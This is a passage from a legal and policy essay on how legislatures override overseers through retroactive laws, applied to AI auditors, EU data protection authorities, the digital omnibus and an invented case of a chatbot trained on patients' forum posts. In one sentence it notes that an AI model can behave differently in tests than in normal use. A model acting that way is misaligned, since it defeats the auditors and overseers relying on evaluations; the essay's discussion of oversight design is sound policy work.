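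The lack of examples suggests, but does not prove, that an overseer needs someone with their own lawsuit, whose right to a fair hearing or to property gives judges a reason to intervene.

### Why the share of wins is misleading

The share of wins in the table, nearly half, is weak evidence about retroactive laws in general, because these are leading cases and not a random sample. The guide to Article 6 lists about as many state wins as losses, but its compilers also chose judgments for their importance.

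A proper estimate would need a list of every retroactive law and how each fared in court. The Australian count of retrospective laws and the Sénat's count of French validation laws are a start, but neither records what courts did with the laws. Many of these laws never reach a court. Before 2010, the Constitutional Council reviewed a French validation law on an obscure subject only if senior politicians referred it, and the people it affected could not ask for a review.

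The cases that reach court are also unusual. Somebody must have enough money at stake to sue for years, so refinery owners and building societies are more likely to do so than people who have lost a few hundred pounds in benefits. Other cases settle before judgment. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that people tend to settle when the likely result is clear, so judges decide a disproportionate number of close cases. Their argument probably applies less to challenges to statutes, because a government that settles with one claimant may prompt thousands more to sue.

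The sample also misses bills that never passed in their original form. New Zealand's exemption for the ANZ lawsuit was a success for the claimants, but no court ordered it. Legislators may drop or narrow many other bills because their lawyers expect to lose in court, so a strict court could have a large effect while striking down very few laws.

Together, these gaps probably make courts seem to undo retroactive laws more often than they do, because laws that nobody challenges stay in force and are likely to far outnumber those that lawyers abandon at the drafting stage.

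### Winning the case without getting the old remedy back

A court can find a retroactive law unlawful and still leave the claimant with much less than before. The Strasbourg judges, for example, cannot annul a national law. They can award money to the applicants, but others with identical claims may have to bring their own cases. Stran did unusually well because the judgment required Greece to pay the full arbitration award with interest. But the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that supervises such judgments, had to press Greece to pay, and the money arrived in 1997, thirteen years after the arbitrators ruled.

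A court can strike down a retroactive law so late that the ruling has little effect. In December 1996 French legislators validated the contract to build and run the Stade de France, the national stadium near Paris, then under construction for the 1998 football World Cup. The Constitutional Council struck down the validation in February 2011 because Parliament had not specified which legal defect it was curing. By then the stadium had been open for thirteen years, and about half of the thirty-year contract had run. According to Sponsoring.fr's *Stade de France la concession devient attaquable*, the decision only made it possible to challenge the contract.

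Vegotex did win on another point, because Belgium had taken more than thirteen years to decide its case. The judges awarded no damages for the delay, holding that the finding in Vegotex's favour was sufficient compensation.

Review before a law takes effect avoids most of these problems. When the Constitutional Council rejected the first structured-loans law, French public borrowers kept all their claims without having to sue for years to recover them. But the Council had objected mainly to the law's breadth, so Parliament passed a narrower law the following July, which ended the borrowers' claims over the missing figure.

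## Designing AI auditors whose findings are hard to overturn

Courts have rarely helped an overseer after a legislature has overridden its finding, so an AI auditor needs protection before a dispute begins. Most AI auditors have very little, since several can only advise and those that can issue binding orders rely mainly on ordinary legislation, which legislators can amend.

### Who can rule against an AI developer at the end of 2026

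| Body | Effect of its findings | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Binding on developers of general-purpose models, through the European Commission | An EU regulation, plus the Commission's own treaty status |
| National AI authorities in the EU | Binding, including orders to withdraw an AI system | An EU regulation and national law |
| National data protection authorities in the EU | Binding, including bans on using data | The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights |
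| EDPS | Binding on EU bodies | The treaties and Charter for its data protection work, an EU regulation for its AI work |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Advisory | Government policy |
| UK AI Security Institute | Advisory | Government policy |
| Private auditors | Whatever the contract provides | Contract law |

The AI Office is part of the Commission (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), so it is not independent of the EU's executive. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and make them restrict or withdraw a model. Unlike the EDPS, the Commission can challenge any EU law in court without showing that the law affects it. But it also proposes nearly all EU legislation, so a law that overrode the AI Office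 would normally start as the Commission's own proposal.

The EDPS describes itself as the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority". The treaties guarantee its independence only when it supervises the use of personal data, while its AI powers come from the AI Act, an ordinary regulation. After the Europol judgment, it probably couldn't sue if legislators overrode one of its orders about AI.

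In the United States, CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department, tests new models under a voluntary framework. A bad result doesn't by itself stop a release, though the government can use other powers, such as export controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies agreed in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the accord creates no legally binding rules. The British institute also tests models by agreement and can't order a company to do anything.

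A private auditor's contract can require a developer to delay a release after a bad finding, but the developer can often renegotiate the contract or hire another auditor. A government doesn't need a retroactive law to override a finding that a company is free to ignore, so for now retroactive legalisation is a problem mainly in Europe.

### What the EU's digital omnibus would change

The digital omnibus is a package of amendments to EU technology law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. So far only the part on the AI Act has become law. Member states confirmed a compromise on it in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it has been in force since July and postpones some of the Act's deadlines. The postponement is not retroactive where the duties had not yet begun.

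The part on data protection is more contentious. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. One basis is consent, and another is "legitimate interest", which requires the company to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. Developers often rely on legitimate interest to train models, but whether it covers training is disputed. In June 2024, for example, Meta postponed training on European users' public posts at the request of Ireland's data protection authority, then went ahead in May 2025.

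The Commission proposed a new article, 88c, to confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest. Agence Europe (2026) reports that the European data protection authorities supported this in February, as long as legislators added safeguards. National governments opposed the article in April. The law firm Noerr notes that they moved its substance into a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force.

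On 21 October the EU member states changed course and agreed on an article covering both the development and the operation of AI. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole. People would keep a right to object. The article is only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the Parliament's political camps far apart.

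If the article passes, much of what authorities have questioned would become legal in future. The campaign group noyb calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the privacy activist Max Schrems warned that everything people "have ever entered into digital systems" would become available to AI companies. Noerr welcomed the Commission's original version because it would reduce legal uncertainty.

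The article's effect on past training is less clear. EU legislation normally applies to the past only if legislators expressly say so, so the old text would still govern training that a developer finished in 2024. But because the article also covers operation, a developer could argue that it may now lawfully run an old model, no matter how it trained the model. It could also argue that the article only clarified what the GDPR had always allowed, much as Canadian officials argued for Bill C-4. No court has considered either argument. They matter because the European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that an authority may order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model.

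Another proposal, Article 41a, would have taken power from the overseers by letting the Commission, not the Board, decide when data stripped of names stops being personal. The Board and the EDPS asked legislators to delete it, and national governments agreed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises that decision.

### The 2026 proposals for auditing frontier AI

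Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an outline for US legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Under the outline, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

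Anthropic had published a more detailed framework in June. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. It would require independent testing and let the government delay or block a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access.

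The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a serious weakness in another federal proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but not let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A government could therefore defeat the auditor by understaffing it, without passing a new law. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

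None of Amodei's five principles is about protecting a finding from later legislation, but they would create findings worth protecting. It is doubtful that Congress will adopt them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when the Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

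### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larch trains a medical chatbot on 2 million people's posts in patient forums without telling them. One of them, Elena, wrote about her cancer treatment. Hospitals use the chatbot to draft letters. Larch's rival Birch paid €30 million for data it could lawfully use.

On 1 March a public auditor finds that Larch trained its model unlawfully and orders it to withdraw the model within 90 days. The government says that hospitals depend on the chatbot and that the law was unclear. On 15 April it introduces a bill with this deeming clause: "Courts must treat any use of personal data to train an AI model before this Act as lawful." The bill becomes law on 20 May, ten days before the deadline. Larch keeps its model, Elena loses her claim, and Birch has spent €30 million for nothing.

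### Constitutional or treaty rank

A constitution or treaty can prevent the government of the day from abolishing or controlling an auditor. EU data protection authorities have this protection, and the Court of Justice has enforced it in three well-known judgments.

In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010), the Court found that Germany's states had too much control over the authorities that checked private companies' use of data. The risk that an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to suit its supervisors was enough, even without proof of interference. *Commission v Austria* (C-614/10, 2012) concerned an authority whose managing member was a federal official supervised by a superior. Its staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12, 2014), Hungary had cut short its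 commissioner's six-year term by replacing his office with a new authority.

These judgments would help if the government told the auditor to drop the Larch case or dismissed its head for pursuing it, although the Hungarian judgment came more than two years after the commissioner's removal and did not return him to office. They would probably not stop the deeming clause. In the German case the Court accepted that legislators may define an authority's powers, and all three disputes concerned control over the authority, not a change in the rules it applied.

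The Europol and Hamburg cases count against relying on an auditor's legal rank. The EDPS is protected by treaty, yet it could not even get a ruling on whether the new articles were valid. In Hamburg, legislators used an ordinary law to cut the powers of a constitutionally protected commissioner. The Greek decision on phone tapping is more encouraging, because the judges relied on the rights of the people under surveillance. A constitutional right for Elena to control her medical data might therefore protect the withdrawal order better than a constitutional article about the auditor. But the Greek court restored a power rather than a finding, so applying its reasoning to a withdrawal order is conjecture.

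### Standing, and going to court first

A legislature could give the auditor a right to challenge any law that changes the effect of one of its final orders. Campos Sánchez-Bordona proposed something close to this for the EDPS, which he thought should be able to sue over a provision "specifically aimed at neutralising" its decision. This narrow right would let the auditor in the Larch case contest the deeming clause but not a reform that allowed similar training from next year. That limit largely answers the Council's fear that an overseer could contest every reform in its field.

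The Court of Justice rejected his approach, so the main evidence for this feature is the gap its judgment left. The Canadian gun registry case offers a partial substitute, because the information commissioner sued together with a person whose request the law had blocked. Elena could take that person's role here.

Standing lets the auditor bring a case but doesn't ensure that it will win. Canadian and Australian judges have upheld clearly written retroactive laws, and they would probably uphold this bill unless it breached a higher-ranking law. If the auditor's right to sue comes from an ordinary statute, the bill can repeal that right in the same clause that rescues Larch.

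An auditor can better protect its order by having a court turn it into a judgment before legislators act. If the law required the auditor to seek a court's confirmation and the court to decide within 60 days, the auditor would have its judgment by 30 April, three weeks before the Act. The British swaps case supports this design because the council's auditor won a lasting court ruling, whereas New Zealand's Commerce Commission settled with the banks.

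However, a judgment is not final until the appeals are over, and Larch would certainly appeal. Even a final judgment may protect compensation for the past better than it protects a withdrawal order. The US Supreme Court's order to remove the Wheeling bridge, for example, lost its force when Congress changed the law. It is also unknown whether courts could reliably judge a disputed AI audit in 60 days.

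### Short deadlines and remedies that take effect at once

Larch's 90 days gave the government time to pass a law before anything happened to the model. Europol's deadlines were also still running when the amended regulation took effect. If the auditor had suspended the chatbot within a week, hospitals would have had to find an alternative by mid-March. The government would have had to bring back a product that had been found unlawful, which is harder to defend than keeping an existing service running. India's unlicensed buildings are another argument for early suspension, because each month of construction strengthened the case for keeping them.

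However, an immediate remedy can also push the legislature to legalise the practice sooner. Iceland's appeals board annulled the salmon licences outright, and parliament responded in 13 days. Hospitals in difficulty might prompt a similarly quick response.

The order should also distinguish between suspending a model and erasing it. Larch can restart a suspended model but may never recover an erased one. The Hamburg court eventually found the order to delete the face templates unlawful. Instead of ordering immediate erasure, the auditor could have Larch place the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, in a sealed store under a court's control. Larch would delete them only after losing its last appeal.

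Individual remedies would not help much. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model, so the right to object becomes largely theoretical. Elena needs an order that covers the whole model. It should probably also cover any successor that Larch trains on the old model's answers. Otherwise, Larch could wait until the successor was ready and then withdraw the original without much loss. This last safeguard is conjecture, since none of the earlier disputes involved a product that could help build its replacement.

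### Publication and notice to those affected

Elena can't sue over training that she doesn't know about. In Greece, an opposition politician found out only through a check for spyware that his phone had been tapped. The auditor should therefore publish its finding within days, and Larch should have to tell the forums' users. It could do this through the forums, without first identifying 2 million people.

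Publicity can also change a retroactive bill, though it does not reliably stop a determined majority. In New Zealand, opponents of the law for lenders far outnumbered supporters in submissions to parliament, and the committee then exempted the existing lawsuit. But Ontario's government closed access to the premier's phone logs despite press coverage, and Canada's federal parties passed Bill C-4 after a Senate committee objected.

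Publishing a mistaken finding could ruin Larch's reputation before a court corrected it, and some audits reveal security weaknesses that attackers could use. The auditor can reduce these risks by publishing its legal reasoning but withholding dangerous technical details, and by giving a successful appeal the same prominence as the original finding. That would not fully repair the damage from a mistaken finding, because a hospital that has moved to Birch may not come back.

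### Private claims

Judges have a clearer reason to resist a retroactive law when a lawsuit is already pending. The European Court of Human Rights requires compelling grounds before a legislature may influence the outcome of a pending case, and New Zealand's exemption protected only customers who had already sued. People who are slow to learn about a breach are therefore the most exposed to retroactive laws.

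The law could reduce this problem by treating one representative claim as if all 2 million people had sued. It could also fix a modest sum per person, such as €50, so that nobody would have to prove how much harm a forum post had caused. Larch would then owe €100 million. At €1,000 per person it would owe €2 billion and might go bankrupt, which would strengthen the argument for a rescue. The New Zealand banks used very large estimates of their industry's liability effectively, so a smaller fixed sum may be more secure than a larger one, though no case tests this directly.

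Private claims can still fail completely. Congress ended the lawsuits against telephone companies over warrantless surveillance, and Bill C-4 made no exception for three residents who had won twice. In a country whose constitution does not protect pending claims, Elena's claim would depend mostly on political support.

### An external supervisor

The parliament that rescues Larch can't amend an international obligation on its own. If the country belongs to the EU, its deeming clause would conflict with the GDPR, at least while the GDPR itself forbade the training. In the Walloon permits case, the Court of Justice told national judges to disregard a regional law that failed the European test. It went further in *Workplace Relations Commission* (C-378/17, 2018), a dispute about age limits for joining the Irish police, and held that a specialist body responsible for enforcing EU law must itself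 disregard conflicting national legislation. The auditor could then keep enforcing its order without waiting for a court to strike the Act down.

This is probably the strongest protection available to the auditor in the Larch case, but it depends on EU legislators not changing the rule. If they wrote the deeming clause into the GDPR, only the treaties and the Charter would rank above it, as in the Europol dispute.

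Outside the EU, external supervision is slower and weaker. Iceland took almost five years to reform its salmon law under European pressure. Such a delay would matter even more with AI, because Larch might replace its chatbot within a year or two. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI provides for a conference of its parties but no court. An external supervisor would need the power to order a temporary halt. The EU's Court of Justice can do this, and in 2021 it fined Poland €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order about judges. No international body has comparable powers over AI worldwide, and we can only guess whether governments would ever agree to one.

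### Conditions on passing a retroactive law

A legislature may sometimes need to act retroactively, so it could set conditions in advance instead of forbidding such laws.

If the auditor's opinion were required, the auditor would have perhaps 30 days to comment on the bill. Governments dropped the proposed Article 41a from the digital omnibus after the data protection authorities objected, which is some evidence that opinions matter. But Australia's Ombudsman published detailed findings on welfare debts, and parliament still did not adopt the suggested large-scale waiver.

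A separate vote would keep the rescue of Larch out of a budget bill. All three Canadian laws were passed in omnibus bills, although the governments probably had the votes to pass them separately.

An expiry date would give Larch extra time to comply instead of permanent forgiveness. Larch might have 12 months to retrain the chatbot on lawful data before the original order applied again. Iceland's reformed rules on temporary licences work similarly. Canada's senators added an expiry date to the privacy rules in Bill C-4, but the House of Commons removed it.

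Compensation makes a rescue more expensive if the right party pays enough. If Larch pays €5 million to avoid the order while Birch paid €30 million for its data, breaking the law was still cheaper. Larch should therefore pay at least what lawful data would have cost, with a share going to people like Elena. India's basic charge of 1 per cent of a project's cost shows the danger of charging too little. Australia's payments were more generous, but the government decided how much it owed and used general revenue to pay it.

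A parliament could usually override all four conditions by starting the bill with the words "Despite any other Act", because it can repeal its own earlier procedural rules. Ministers would still have to announce that they were setting a safeguard aside. To bind legislators, the conditions need constitutional rank or a court like the French Constitutional Council, which has rejected validation laws that were too broad. Even in France, the government got most of what it wanted with a second, narrower law.

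### Several auditors in different jurisdictions

If hospitals in three countries use the chatbot, auditors in all three can examine it. A law in Larch's home country wouldn't affect orders in the other two. Sharing evidence would also help, because an auditor abroad with a copy of Larch's training records could preserve them, much as Quebec's lawsuit saved its part of the Canadian gun registry.

This works less well inside a federation or the EU. Bill C-4 removed a provincial commissioner's authority over federal parties, and the digital omnibus would change the law for every national data protection authority at once. In the United States, Congress could override state rules on AI. Anthropic argues that Congress should do so only if the federal regime matches or exceeds the strongest measures in the company's own framework, and only for the functions Congress expressly takes over.

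Several auditors also cost more than one and may give conflicting orders. The research group CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), praises US states for trying different approaches but finds that governments disagree on basic definitions and on which developers the rules should cover. Larch might also leave a small country rather than retrain its model for that country. No case yet shows one country's AI auditor preserving a finding that another country's parliament had overridden.

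### When legislators should be able to overrule an auditor

Elected legislators must be able to correct bad law, so an auditor whose findings no legislature could override would be hard to reconcile with democracy. Data protection authorities interpret broad terms such as "personal data", and a strict reading can have large economic effects that nobody voted for. *Truth on the Market* complains of an enforcement culture that resists any meaningful limit on that term. Sometimes the law itself is defective. An accidental rule in Australia, for example, could make the parent who provided most of a child's care pay child support.

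This is a good reason not to ban retroactive laws altogether. It is a weaker reason to pass this one, because parliament can permit training on forum posts from next month without declaring that Larch complied last year. Larch might object that withdrawing a model it could lawfully train again a month later would be wasteful. It may be right, and the auditor could then reasonably let the model keep running. But that does not settle what Larch owes Elena, or whether it should keep the advantage it gained over Birch.

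Auditors also make mistakes. The Hamburg commissioner's order failed in court, and the EDPS took the six-month limit it applied to Europol from a neighbouring provision. AI auditors may err more often, since their methods are new and a model can behave differently in tests than in normal use. Developers who pay for private audits may also prefer lenient ones. An appeal is generally a better remedy for these mistakes than a bill, since a court can examine the evidence in a particular case and legislators rarely do. But a government's wish to legislate is much easier to understand if an appeal would take five years.

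Another objection is that technology can change faster than a constitution. Amodei argues that regulators often lack the information they need, and that people tend to understand a technology's effects only when it has become hard to control. He thinks AI legislation written in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of being ineffective. A constitution that fixed a limit of 10²⁵ operations could soon cover the wrong models, and amending it might take years.

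Legislators can avoid much of this by entrenching the procedure and leaving technical limits to ordinary rules. Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. But procedures become outdated too. A developer can only fully comply with an order to "withdraw" a model if it controls every copy, which it doesn't once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. It would be safer to entrench only the auditor's independence, its right to sue and its access to evidence.

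The hardest objection is that immediate remedies can do harm. A suspension could bankrupt Larch if it is a small company, even though a court has kept its weights safe, and a patient could suffer if a hospital letter arrives late. Suppose each day of suspension costs Larch and its users €500,000, and one order in five is wrong. The expected cost of wrongful suspension is then 0.2 × 60 × €500,000, or €6 million per order, if a court decides within 60 days, and €60 million if it takes 600.

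Immediate suspension is therefore much easier to justify where courts are quick. The auditor could also give hospitals an extra month while stopping new customers at once, and the state could compensate Larch if the order turned out to be wrong. Compensation might make a cautious auditor hesitate, particularly if the money came from its own budget. It would be better to pay from general revenue, even though taxpayers would then bear the cost of the auditor's mistakes.
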